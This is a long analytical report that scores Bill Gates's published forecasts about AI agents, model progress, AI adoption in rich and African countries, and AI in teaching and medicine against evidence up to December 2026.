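# Bill Gates's predictions about AI agents, work and society, scored

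## How can Gates's AI forecasts be scored, and how did those made before 2023 turn out?

Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft and now chairs the Gates Foundation, a charity that works mainly on health and education. Since 1995 he has published forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). They cover software that acts as a personal assistant, the progress of language models (systems that learn from large amounts of text, such as those behind ChatGPT), teaching, medicine, jobs, and the danger AI might pose. Several forecasts include dates, some of which have passed as of December 2026.

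Gates has a close view of the field. He has worked full-time in philanthropy since 2008 but stayed on Microsoft's board until 2020, according to *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. He wrote in his March 2023 essay *The Age of AI has Begun* that he had been meeting with the team at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, since 2016.

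Gates also has money in the industry. In an August 2026 essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, he acknowledged deep financial ties to technology companies. The profits from his investments will go to his foundation, which plans to spend its remaining $200 billion over two decades, according to the AFP summary in TechCentral.ie's *Bill Gates warns world unprepared for AI upheaval* (2026). In an earlier essay, *AI is about to completely change how you use computers* (November 2023), he made a smaller disclosure, that he had invested in the company behind Pix, a service that recommends films and shows. The scoring ignores his investments because they don't make a forecast more or less true. They matter a little where Gates is the main witness to an event, as he is for the 2022 biology exam, the most striking story in his early record.

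### The scoring rule

A forecast needs a claim, a deadline, and a test that could come out against it.

This report scores Gates's own words wherever they exist, because headlines and paraphrases tend to drop a "could" or an "I think", and sometimes the date.

Each forecast's deadline is counted from the day Gates made it, using the later end of any range he gave. In *The Age of AI has Begun* he expected AI to change teaching within "the next five to 10 years". The programmer Simon Willison linked to the essay on his weblog on 21 March 2023, so that forecast cannot fail before March 2033. A forecast that something will *not* happen fails on the day it happens, even if the deadline is still years away.

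How a forecast should be scored depends on whether it predicts what technology will be available or how people will respond to it. Gates's 2023 forecast that "anyone who's online will be able to have a personal assistant" would come true if everyone online could get a good assistant, even if most people ignored it. His 1995 forecast that people who found humanised computers creepy would come to like them has to be scored on evidence of people's attitudes, because product launches don't show whether people like the products.

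Five verdicts are possible.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Came true | What Gates described had happened by the deadline. |
| Partly true | A substantial part had happened by the deadline and another part had not. |
| Failed | The deadline passed without it, or events contradicted the forecast earlier. Too slow counts as well as too fast. |
| Not yet due | The deadline lies ahead. A note adds whether the forecast is on course. |
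| Cannot be scored | Gates gave no deadline, or the claim is so loose that nothing could count against it. |

This rule is strict, but a forecaster can escape it by staying vague. In March 2023 Gates put the arrival of an AI able to do everything a human brain can at "a decade away or a century away", a range too wide to be proved wrong. When a forecast has no date, we can still ask what became of the idea and whether Gates himself thinks it came late.

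### The agents of 1995

Gates's first book, *The Road Ahead*, came out in November 1995. He wrote it with Nathan Myhrvold, then a senior Microsoft technologist, and the journalist Peter Rinearson. The book is about the "information highway", the network he expected to connect homes, schools and offices. It discusses the worry that such a network would bury people in information. Gates listed five remedies: queries, filters, spatial navigation, hyperlinks and agents. He thought agents promised to be the easiest to use.

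Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet preserves the relevant pages. Gates imagined a personal agent that would represent its owner on the network, with "a personality you'll be able to talk to". Elsewhere in the chapter, he defined an agent as "a filter that has taken on a personality and seems to show initiative". The important part is memory. Ordinary software stays the same once a programmer has finished it, whereas "softer software", his name for the new kind, would learn its owner's needs "in pretty much the same way a human assistant does". In his example, you can't ask a new assistant on the first day to lay out a document like a memo from some weeks ago, or to send a copy to everybody who ought to know, but after some months the assistant has learned the routine.

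Gates also predicted that the agent would build a profile of its owner's tastes, partly from questionnaires and partly from watching what the owner read and bought, and would use it to prepare surprises. Elon University has this passage too, along with his warning that there would be much controversy over who could see the profile. He also expected the software to be sociable. It might behave like a celebrity or a cartoon character, he wrote in a passage that the South African Mail & Guardian printed. Some people found this creepy, but he believed that "even they will come to like it", as Elon University recorded.

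None of these passages gives a date. The only period Gates mentioned, months and years, is how long an assistant needs to learn the job. The closest thing to a deadline is his remark in the foreword, quoted in GeekWire's *The Road Ahead at 30* (2025), that this was a serious book, "although ten years from now it may not appear that way". Gates was inviting readers to judge him in 2005, but he did not promise them agents by then.

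The book changed substantially within a year. Microsoft had planned on its own network, MSN, as the way onto the information highway, and the word "internet" appears only a couple of times in the hardback, as Rinearson recalled to GeekWire. On 7 December 1995, weeks after publication, Gates turned Microsoft towards the internet. He and Rinearson then spent several months on a revision, and the paperback of October 1996 was 20,000 words longer, according to CatalogIt's *1995- The Road Ahead, Bill Gates*. The prediction about agents stayed the same. GeekWire quotes sentences on them that differ by a few words from the 1995 pages, so they presumably come from the paperback, and they make the same claim that the computer will remember past activities and find patterns in them. Gates rewrote the book because he had misjudged which network would win, but he evidently saw no reason to rethink the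 assistant.

### Bob, Clippy and a late admission

Microsoft tried the sociable part of this idea twice in the 1990s. Computerworld describes Microsoft Bob as an overlay on Windows that arranged programs inside cartoon pictures of a home, for people who knew little about software. It became a standing joke, but Gates still defended the idea. At a Microsoft research meeting in July 2013, someone asked how ordinary consumers could use software as a computer scientist does. Gates brought up Bob and called it premature, according to The Next Web's *Gates name-checks Microsoft Bob, calls the former product ‘premature’ for its time* (2013).

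Clippy was an assistant that Microsoft included in Office and later dropped. In 2023 Gates conceded that users "didn't exactly embrace" such helpers, but said that "Clippy was a bot, not an agent." In his usage, a bot works inside one program, steps in when the user types a certain word or asks for help, and remembers nothing between uses.

By the standard of the 1995 text, which already made memory the point of an agent, Clippy never was one. This mostly answers the reasonable suspicion that Gates drew the distinction only because the product had flopped. But it doesn't support his separate claim that doubters would come to like humanised software once they had tried it, because people tried Bob and Clippy and didn't like them.

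In 2020, on the 25th anniversary of *The Road Ahead*, Gates wrote that he had been "probably too optimistic" about digital agents, as quoted in Thurrott's *Bill Gates Looks Back on “The Road Ahead”*. Microsoft's Cortana, Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa existed by then, but he called using them "far from the rich experience I had in mind in 1995", and they did not learn their owner's preferences as a human assistant would.

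Six years later, AI can clearly hold a conversation. Gates told GeekWire in August 2026 that he spends nights discussing sodium batteries with Claude and ChatGPT. In his view, AI still falls short on learning. Agents need a lasting memory that works across different contexts, and AI does not yet know its user the way an assistant familiar with that person's relationships and use of time would. The taste profile arrived long before either ability, but without an agent. Music and video services have for years chosen what to offer based on what each customer has played, and the dispute over who may see those records has been as heated as he expected.

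Gates's 1995 forecast of agents cannot be scored under the rule because he set no deadline. If the foreword's ten years count as a deadline, the forecast failed. After 31 years, about half of it has come true.

The same book contains a forecast that does have a deadline, Gates's own lifetime. He wrote that programs would eventually "recreate some elements of human intelligence", but added, "I don't think it's likely to happen in my lifetime". His reason was that every earlier prediction of a major advance in AI had proved too optimistic. GeekWire found the passage uncharacteristically cautious.

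In August 2026, when Gates was 70, he told the New York Times that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code was "in a meaningful sense better than I am" at writing software, the subject he knows best, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The forecast failed, because he wrote "some elements" and programming is surely one. One could object that he was writing about computers with human understanding and common sense, which is how he described the researchers' goal in the same discussion, and people still argue about how much of either today's systems have.

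### The biology exam

In early 2017 Gates told Reddit users that the advance he most wanted to see would come "when computers can read and understand information like humans do", according to the World Economic Forum's *The breakthrough Bill Gates is waiting for* (2017). He added that a computer could not yet read a textbook and pass a test, because nobody had found a way for it to represent knowledge.

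Five years later, Gates turned this into a challenge, as he recounts in *The Age of AI has Begun*. In mid-2022, impressed by OpenAI's steady progress, he asked the team to train an AI to pass the Advanced Placement biology exam. American secondary-school students take Advanced Placement exams at the end of college-level courses and are graded from 1 to 5. He chose biology because he thought the exam tested critical thinking as well as facts. The model had to answer "questions that it hasn't been specifically trained for". He told the team he would consider success a real advance, and he expected the task to "keep them busy for two or three years".

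OpenAI came back in September 2022. Its GPT model got 59 of the exam's 60 multiple-choice questions right and wrote answers to six open-ended ones. An outside expert marked the whole test and gave it a 5, which Gates equates with an A or A+ in a college course. The people in the room then asked the model a question unrelated to biology, about what to say to a father with a sick child. Gates thought its reply was probably better than most of them would have given.

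Gates had expected the work to last until at least the middle of 2024, but it took roughly a tenth of the time he had allowed. His forecast failed because it was too slow. (Someone who reads it as "within three years" would have to count it as true, but "keep them busy" is an estimate of how long the work would take.) Gates published his expectation only after he knew the outcome, so the figure of two or three years rests on his memory. Even if he had really expected one year, the forecast would still have been too slow.

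It is harder to say how much the exam shows about understanding. Biology textbooks, revision guides and old exam questions are easy to find on the web, so the model's training text may have included some of the 60 questions with their answers, or close variants of them. The model could have answered those by recall, with small adjustments for the variants. A right answer shows the critical thinking for which Gates chose the exam only if the question was unlike anything in the training text. His condition ruled out special training on the questions, but they could still have been in the general training text. Gates does not report that anyone checked, so it is unclear how many of the 59 right answers required more than recall and small adjustments.

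The open-ended answers are better evidence, since the model had to compose them and satisfy an expert. Human students also practise on old papers, and their top scores still count. But the faults Gates listed in the same essay are evidence against human-like understanding. The models of the day got mathematics problems wrong because they struggled with abstract reasoning, and when asked for travel advice they might recommend hotels that did not exist, a mistake few students with a top grade in biology would make. The model passed the test, as Gates had hoped in 2017, but an exam with familiar questions can't show whether it understood the material "like humans do".

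### Which way he erred

Gates erred in both directions before language models arrived. In the same book, he expected agents too soon but was far too slow in his remark about human intelligence. When language models arrived, he expected too little of them on the biology exam.

Gates's errors seem to differ by subject more than by date. He expected a product, the assistant that knows its owner, too early, and in both 1995 and 2022 he expected advances in what machines could do too late. A plausible reason is that an assistant needs a lasting memory, a way to work across other companies' programs, and an owner willing to hand over private information, none of which comes with a better exam score. Gates wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet worked out how an agent should store what it knows about a person. When he forecast ability, he relied on the disappointing record of past AI forecasts, which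 eventually stopped being a good guide. This pattern is weak evidence because it rests on three forecasts, only one of which gave a number of years. Still, his later remarks are consistent with it. In 2020 he said that some things had happened "even faster or more dramatically than I imagined", as GeekWire reported, and in 2026 he said that recent progress in AI had far surpassed his expectations.

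In the afterword to his book *The Road Ahead*, Gates wrote that people overestimate the next two years and underestimate the next ten. People still repeat this rule of thumb, and the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom quotes it in its own *The Road Ahead* (2015). His remark about human intelligence fits the rule, since it underestimated the long run. The other two errors contradict it. The agents he described had not arrived after ten years, or after 25, and AI passed the exam in a few months, when he had expected it to take at least two years.

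## Are AI models still improving, and are personal agents replacing apps?

In October 2023 Gates told the German business newspaper Handelsblatt that the technology behind ChatGPT had reached a limit. About two weeks later, in a 9 November essay on how AI would change the use of computers, he predicted that agents built on this technology would make separate apps unnecessary within five years.

The two forecasts can both be right. If the models of 2023 were already capable enough, agents mainly needed memory, lower prices and fewer mistakes. Gates told Handelsblatt that he expected AI to become cheaper and more accurate in the "next two to five years".

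### GPT-5 and the plateau

OpenAI's best model at the time was GPT-4, released that March. "We have reached a plateau," Gates said, according to a translation in BizPac Review (2023). The article gives the claim that GPT-5 would not be much better than GPT-4 in the newspaper's words rather than as a quote from Gates.

Gates admitted that he could be wrong, and that "many good people" at OpenAI, including its chief executive Sam Altman, were convinced GPT-5 would be significantly better, according to The Decoder's *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4*. The headline of Firstpost's 26 October article, *ChatGPT, Generative AI have peaked, OpenAI’s GPT-5 won’t be much better*, left out both caveats.

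He measured progress against the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he called "incredible" and did not expect to see again. An older doubt may also have influenced him. In February 2023 he had told Forbes that he hadn't believed OpenAI's approach would scale, because its models had no explicit symbolic logic (reasoning rules that programmers write by hand). The Decoder adds that OpenAI had changed his mind.

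GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) compares it with GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test across many academic subjects. The score rose from 75% to 85% in English and from 69% to 87% in Japanese, so wrong answers fell by two-fifths in English and by more than half in Japanese. GPT-4o was already better than the GPT-4 of 2023, so these figures probably understate the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 that Gates was forecasting.

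Many users were nevertheless disappointed. Gamepressure's *Bill Gates already said 2 years ago that ChatGPT-5 wouldn't be a revolution* described a negative reception and credited Gates with foresight. A University of Edinburgh piece asked whether AI had just plateaued. It listed the gains Altman claimed, such as better programming and slightly fewer invented facts, but objected that the model still could not tell whether its statements were accurate.

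But these users were comparing GPT-5 with OpenAI's promises and with the models they had been using the week before. OpenAI had released GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so its customers had already received much of the improvement. Gates was comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4, and by that standard his forecast failed, though narrowly. Someone could still defend him by taking "much better" to mean another leap as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

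The plateau claim did much worse. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that a model can't solve by recalling old answers, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025 (Chollet et al., *ARC-AGI-2*). By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% (ARC Prize results, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). The best score on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

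Gates's plateau forecast failed even if by "GPT technology" he meant only pretraining, in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. Much of the later progress came from other methods. Developers also trained models by rewarding them for successful answers, let them compute for longer before answering, and gave them tools and software for working through long tasks. The narrower forecast would have been partly right if pretraining had stalled, but Todd counts pretraining among four sources of progress that have all kept working so far.

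Gates has since dropped it. By August 2025 he was saying the speed of AI surprised even him, according to Fortune's *Bill Gates says AI is moving at a speed that ‘surprises’* (2025). In early December 2026, he wrote in *My open letter to Congress about AI* that new models were making fewer mistakes and that AI would soon be "substantially better than people at most tasks".

Two forecasts from the Handelsblatt interview are still open. Gates predicted cheaper, more accurate AI within two to five years, which gives him until October 2028, and that forecast is on course. He also expected researchers to work out how these models produce their answers within "the next decade". That forecast has until 2033, but it's going badly. Speaking to GeekWire in August 2026, Gates himself cited Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, who holds that developers understand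 less of what happens inside their systems as the systems become more capable.

### How common was this mistake?

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, compared predictions with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026 and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI researchers did somewhat better.

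AI has progressed faster in mathematics than nearly everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Its AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Even Todd, whose forecasts were bolder than most, expected AI to score only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026.

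He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often predicted a pace between the old and the new. He also misread test scores. When a model improves steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so low scores can climb abruptly.

The main exception was the leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Gates had heard Altman's more optimistic view of GPT-5 and discounted it.

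Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted in AI 2027, their scenario of very fast AI progress. They raised the estimate to roughly 75% in July.

Todd's review shows that well-informed people kept making Gates's mistake with two more years of evidence. It covers a later period than the Handelsblatt interview, so it can't show that his mistake was reasonable in 2023.

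### What the agents essay promised

Gates posted the essay on 9 November 2023, the day before Fortune (2023) reported it, so his five-year deadline is 9 November 2028. Strictly, the five years apply to the passage about apps and software that knows its user. He dated other claims "in the near future" or not at all, but the essay describes one connected change, so it seems fair to hold all of them to the same deadline. VentureBeat pointed out at the time that Gates already had a stake in personal AI that the essay didn't mention.

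| Forecast | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anyone online can have an AI personal assistant | Not yet due, on course |
| People no longer need different apps for different tasks | Not yet due, behind |
| Agents remember their users and make suggestions unasked | Not yet due, behind |
| People create software by asking for it | Came true |
| Agents replace search sites, many online shops and office programs | Not yet due, behind |
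| No single company dominates | Not yet due, on course |
| People pay for most agents | Not yet due, unclear |
| Earbuds are the first big breakthrough in dealing with agents | Not yet due, behind |

**Making software by asking** is the prediction that has most clearly come true. Gates wrote that you wouldn't need to know how to write code: "You'll just tell your agent what you want." Microsoft describes programmers and non-programmers now doing this through "vibe coding", in which they explain an idea in ordinary language, look at the result and ask for changes.

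Activity on GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, supports the same conclusion. Users uploaded changes 380 million times in the first quarter of 2026, up 78% from a year earlier. Requests by AI agents to add code to a project rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. These figures don't separate amateurs from professionals, and Microsoft sells coding agents, so they are better evidence that agents write a lot of code than that everybody can now make an app. Gates also expected the agent to design a logo and publish the app in an app store, but there is less evidence for that.

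Gates's prediction of **an assistant for anyone online** is on course, judging only by what is available. Today's chatbots are far better than those of November 2023, and they have improved in many languages besides English. But access to a good one still depends on language. The Gates Foundation is working to make models perform as well in African languages as in English, which they evidently don't yet.

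**Memory and initiative** are a harder test. In one of Gates's examples, a friend has just had surgery, and your agent offers to send flowers and then orders them. The agent must know who your friends are, learn about the operation, judge that flowers would be welcome, and have permission to spend your money. Parts of this work today, but combining them would require the lasting memory that Gates still finds missing.

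The same gap holds back **the end of separate apps**. In August 2026, Gates repeated his 2023 forecast almost unchanged. "You won't go to those applications," he told GeekWire. "You'll just go to your personal agent." Less than half of the original five years remained, and this time he gave no date. The success of AI programming may even work against his forecast. GitHub users started 21.3 million new projects in the first quarter of 2026, 45% more than a year before. Many of these will never become apps, but AI makes it easier to build a separate program for every small task.

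On **shopping**, Gates now goes further than he did in 2023. He expects people to stop buying things themselves altogether, but again doesn't say when. Agents can search, compare and write documents, but they will replace search sites, shops and word processors only if most people stop using those. The surveys below suggest that most people don't use agents at all.

**Competition** has gone roughly as he expected. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, and Google and several Chinese companies also offer strong models. It's harder to say whether people will pay for most agents, because revenue figures don't measure how many users rely on free versions.

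**Earbuds** are unlikely to have been the first breakthrough for agents, because the agents that have spread fastest are programming tools, whose users mostly type. GitHub's Copilot has expanded into the command line, where users type instructions, although Gates had called agents the biggest revolution in computing since the move from typed commands to icons. Earbuds may still suit personal agents.

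Gates also listed what was missing in 2023. Agents had no standard way to communicate with each other, which they would need to arrange a meeting between two old college roommates, for example. This problem has been partly solved. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to other programs and data, in November 2024, and Google released Agent2Agent, which connects agents to one another, in April 2025. Gates's essay also raised the problem of how much your agent should reveal to your roommate's, which a shared protocol doesn't settle. Prices have fallen and mistakes have become rarer, but agents still lack a private store for what they learn about their owners.

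### Ability has outrun use

Agents have become much better at paid work in about a year. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tested agents on real freelance projects and counted how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. On 9 November 2026, three years after Gates's essay, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported.

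The public has adopted agents more slowly. The Pew Research Center found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, but a chatbot that answers questions does less than an agent that runs errands. In a June 2026 survey of 7,675 adults, published by a public-relations firm with an interest in the subject, 8% used agents and 40% said they would delegate at least one task to one. The 40% is the weaker figure, because people can say they would delegate a task and never do it.

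Gates's forecast about making software has probably come true first because agents' flaws cause fewer problems in programming. A score of 41.3% still means that the agent fell short on nearly three projects in five, but a programmer can run the code, see that it fails and ask again, so even an unreliable agent is useful. Someone whose agent books the wrong flight may find out at the airport. Programming also needs little knowledge of the user's private life, so the missing memory matters less. If this explanation is right, the essay's other forecasts depend more on reliability and memory than on raw intelligence.

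### Everyday AI in rich countries and in Africa

Six weeks after the agents essay, Gates made a forecast about AI use alone in a letter. He guessed that high-income countries such as the United States were 18 to 24 months away from "significant levels of AI use by the general population", as quoted in Fox Business' *Bill Gates predicts 2024 elections around the world will be ‘turning point’*. African countries would reach a comparable level in "three years or so". Republic World (2023) reported the letter on 19 December 2023, so the deadlines are December 2025 for high-income countries and, if "or so" is read narrowly, December 2026 for African countries.

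The forecast for rich countries came true. Microsoft estimates that 28.3% of Americans aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the second half of 2025. The share was 38.9% in Britain, 44% in France and 60.9% in Singapore. Gates never defined "significant", but more than a quarter of the working-age population surely qualifies. *微软报告* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Microsoft's American figure had risen to 33% by the second quarter of 2026. Pew's 49% is higher partly because Pew asks people what they use, whereas Microsoft estimates use from activity on its own platforms and adjusts for each country's population and internet access.

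Africa is further behind than Gates expected. The South African site TechCentral gives Microsoft's figures for the first quarter of 2026:

| Country | Working-age people using generative AI |
|---|---|
| South Africa | 23.1% |
| Egypt | 14.8% |
| Nigeria | 10.1% |
| Kenya | 8.7% |
| Uganda, Tanzania, Ethiopia | below 8% |

Only South Africa comes close to the Global North's average of 24.7% at Gates's first deadline. The gap between the Global North and the Global South grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026.

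These African figures are shaky, however. Microsoft lacks enough data for some countries, including much of sub-Saharan Africa, and assigns them their region's average, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). A survey found that 97.5% of Kenyan adults who are online had used an AI tool in the past month, the highest rate in the world, according to Whitehead's *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (2026). Microsoft counts everybody of working age, including people without internet access, but this can't explain the whole difference. Both numbers could be right only if about 9% of working-age Kenyans were online, and far more are. The survey may have reached unusually keen users, and Microsoft may miss people who use AI on phones without using its products.

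Even a generous correction would leave most of the region short of Gates's forecast. About 900 million people in sub-Saharan Africa remain offline, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* (October 2026). That is about three-fifths of the region's people, based on the Bank's estimate that the region has 18% of the world's population. Gates's forecast for Africa has two weeks left and is on course to fail. South Africa is the most likely exception.

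## Is AI taking over the work of teachers and doctors?

Gates has given different answers to this question. In his March 2023 essay *The Age of AI has Begun*, he listed teaching and caring for patients among the things "that software never will" do. Less than two years later, he told a television audience that people would not be needed "for most things". Most of his forecasts are more modest than either remark. He expects AI to supply good teaching and medical advice where teachers and doctors are scarce.

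| Made | Forecast | Deadline | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Software revolutionises how people teach and learn | March 2033 | Not yet due, behind |
| March 2023 | AI helps health workers, above all in poor countries | March 2033 | Not yet due, on course |
| March 2023 | Software never does the work of teaching or patient care | None | Cannot be scored |
| April 2023 | AI becomes a teacher's aide and gives feedback on writing | October 2024 | Came true |
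| April 2023 | AI does more for mathematics teaching | October 2024 | Partly true |
| February 2025 | Great medical advice and tutoring become free and commonplace | February 2035 | Not yet due, on course |

Gates applied the five-to-ten-year range directly to education. For health, the range comes from the essay's introduction, where he said he had been thinking about what AI could achieve in that time.

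### Eighteen months from April 2023

Gates set his shortest deadline at the ASU+GSV Summit, an education technology conference in San Diego, held in April 2023 according to the Gates Foundation newsletter *K-12 Momentum* (2023). He told the audience that in the next 18 months AI would "come in as a teacher's aide and give feedback on writing", and would then improve what schools could do in mathematics.

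He was more careful about reading. He expected people to be stunned by AI as "a reading research assistant", which sounds like help for someone who can already read. The headline of NDTV's *Bill Gates Says AI Chatbots Will Teach Children To Read, Write* (2023) turned this into a promise that chatbots would teach children to read and write within 18 months. The article is dated July and places the talk "on Tuesday", so a reader counting from it would also get the deadline wrong by three months. It quotes his remark that AI would become as good a tutor as any human, but Gates gave no date for that, saying only that "we're not that far".

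The forecast about writing was easy to make, since Gates had noted a month earlier that teachers were already using ChatGPT to comment on students' work. Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons, launched its AI tutor Khanmigo in 2023, and Tennessee schools were using it in class in the 2024–25 school year.

Gates's prediction about mathematics was bolder, because ChatGPT could not reliably multiply at the time. Gates explained that it used the same amount of computation on every token (a small unit of text), however hard the problem was. He expected developers to fix this over the next year. In September 2024, 17 months after the talk, OpenAI released o1, a model that works at length on a problem before answering. It solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, against 13% for GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Learning to Reason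 with LLMs* (2024). Gates had the cause right and was only a few months early. But his prediction also covered mathematics lessons, where the gains are much less certain.

### Do students learn more with AI?

Researchers usually report such gains in standard deviations, which measure how widely students' scores are spread. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of students are within one standard deviation of the average. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves a student from the middle of the group to ahead of about 60% of it.

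*Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that students in Sierra Leone gained that much in a trial that Google ran with the organisation Fab AI. The trial covered 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. Half the classes, chosen at random, used Google's chatbot Gemini in half their lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced a topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and the class then discussed it. Gemini mostly asked guiding questions and gave away the solution in only 2.1% of its messages.

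Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. A more serious problem is that the other classes carried on as usual, so the trial can't separate the effect of Gemini from that of the devices, pair work and new lesson format. The estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49. Students who started stronger gained more, and by the trial's figures, a student one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06. Gates had hoped AI would reduce inequality in education, but here it probably widened the gap within each class.

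Students in Tennessee gained far less. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools for two years. In randomly chosen grades, students who were behind in mathematics were assigned to practise on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during their daily remedial sessions. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move a student in the middle of a group of 100 up two or three places. Khan Academy has produced similar gains without an AI tutor.

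Almost all the students tried the tutor, but most hardly used it. The typical student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo is good enough for a motivated student who wants a tutor, but that most students don't treat it as one. The programme may still be good value, because it cost about $15 per student a year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars and raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations.

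University of Maryland students with access to an AI tutor earned lower grades than those without it. The provost wanted evidence before offering the tool to all 40,000 students, according to Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors, who taught 2,379 students, either to add the tutor to their autumn 2025 courses or to teach without it. Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would put a middle student behind nearly two-thirds of the class. Across all courses, the drop was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker evidence.

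The education professor Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, gives good reasons to doubt this result. Only about 15% of the students with access ever used the tool. If all the harm came from using it, those students would have lost an implausible amount, roughly 2.5 standard deviations each, which would take a middle student to the bottom 1% of the class. Perhaps the offer of a tutor changed how instructors taught or how non-users studied, but with so few instructors, chance differences between them could also matter. The tool's default mode gave students the answer, and only two instructors ended the term with it in tutoring mode, which guides students towards one.

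A later trial had a much better result. Instructors at 19 universities designed uses of AI for their courses, and their students gained 0.32 standard deviations (*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, 2026). The tests were mostly supervised pen-and-paper exams, so students couldn't have got the gain by letting AI write their answers.

In the two clear successes, a teacher decided what the students would do with the AI. In Tennessee and Maryland, students could choose whether to use its help, and they mostly didn't. Gates anticipated this at the San Diego conference, where he doubted that AI "immediately helps with the motivational piece" and recalled that Khan Academy had at first mainly helped people like him, who wanted more problems to solve. His March 2023 essay was more hopeful, describing software that would detect when you are losing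 interest and identify what motivates you. This part of the forecast seems furthest behind.

AI may even reduce students' motivation when it helps only the teacher. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, describes a randomised trial in which teachers used AI and their students found the classes less interesting, less enjoyable and less important. AI became a teacher's aide by the time Gates predicted, but saving teachers time doesn't necessarily help their students.

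### Teaching children to read

The prediction in the NDTV headline would have failed if Gates had made it. Direct evidence on early reading is thin, and the best result comes from Amira, a program older than today's chatbots that listens to a child read aloud and analyses the mistakes. In a trial of an earlier version, 178 struggling readers in grades 1 to 4 spent 20 to 25 minutes a day either using the program or reading silently. After seven months, the Amira group scored 0.64 standard deviations higher, according to Evidence for ESSA, a website that reviews research on school programmes. This is a large gain, but silent reading is a weak comparison because it gives no help to a child who is stuck on a word.

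In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues tested a different AI literacy platform in elementary schools. Nearly half of the children left to use it by themselves never did, although the schools had set aside time for it. The others averaged two to five minutes a week. Children encouraged by human tutors used it a little more, but their reading didn't improve. These trials compared AI plus a human helper with AI alone, so they don't show whether the platform works for a child who keeps using it. Boston University's *Study of AI and Human Tutoring for Early Reading Development* is a fairer test because it compares Amira with one-on-one human tutoring.

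In September 2026 the two largest US school districts restricted AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Gates has become more cautious too. In August 2026 he wrote that AI "could also lead to many people learning less", according to Education Week's *Bill Gates’ Stark Warning on AI in Education* (2026). His education forecast runs to 2033, and the bans could be lifted well before then, but schools will have to do more than give students a chatbot if AI is to revolutionise teaching by that date.

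### What he said on television

In February 2025, Jimmy Fallon asked Gates on *The Tonight Show* whether we would still need humans. Gates replied, "Not for most things", which made headlines around the world. The headline of Huddleston's CNBC story, *Bill Gates: Within 10 years AI will replace doctors and teachers*, combined that reply with a deadline Gates had given for something else.

Gates said that intelligence is rare today, giving a great doctor and a great teacher as examples, but that over the next decade it would become "free, commonplace, you know, great medical advice, great tutoring", according to the clip transcript in Grabien's *Bill Gates*. He added that this would help because "we don't have enough doctors". He gave no number of years when he talked about machines making goods and growing food. He said "over time", and began that answer with "Well, we'll decide", as Laptop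 Mag's *Bill Gates says humans will not be needed for "most things"* reports.

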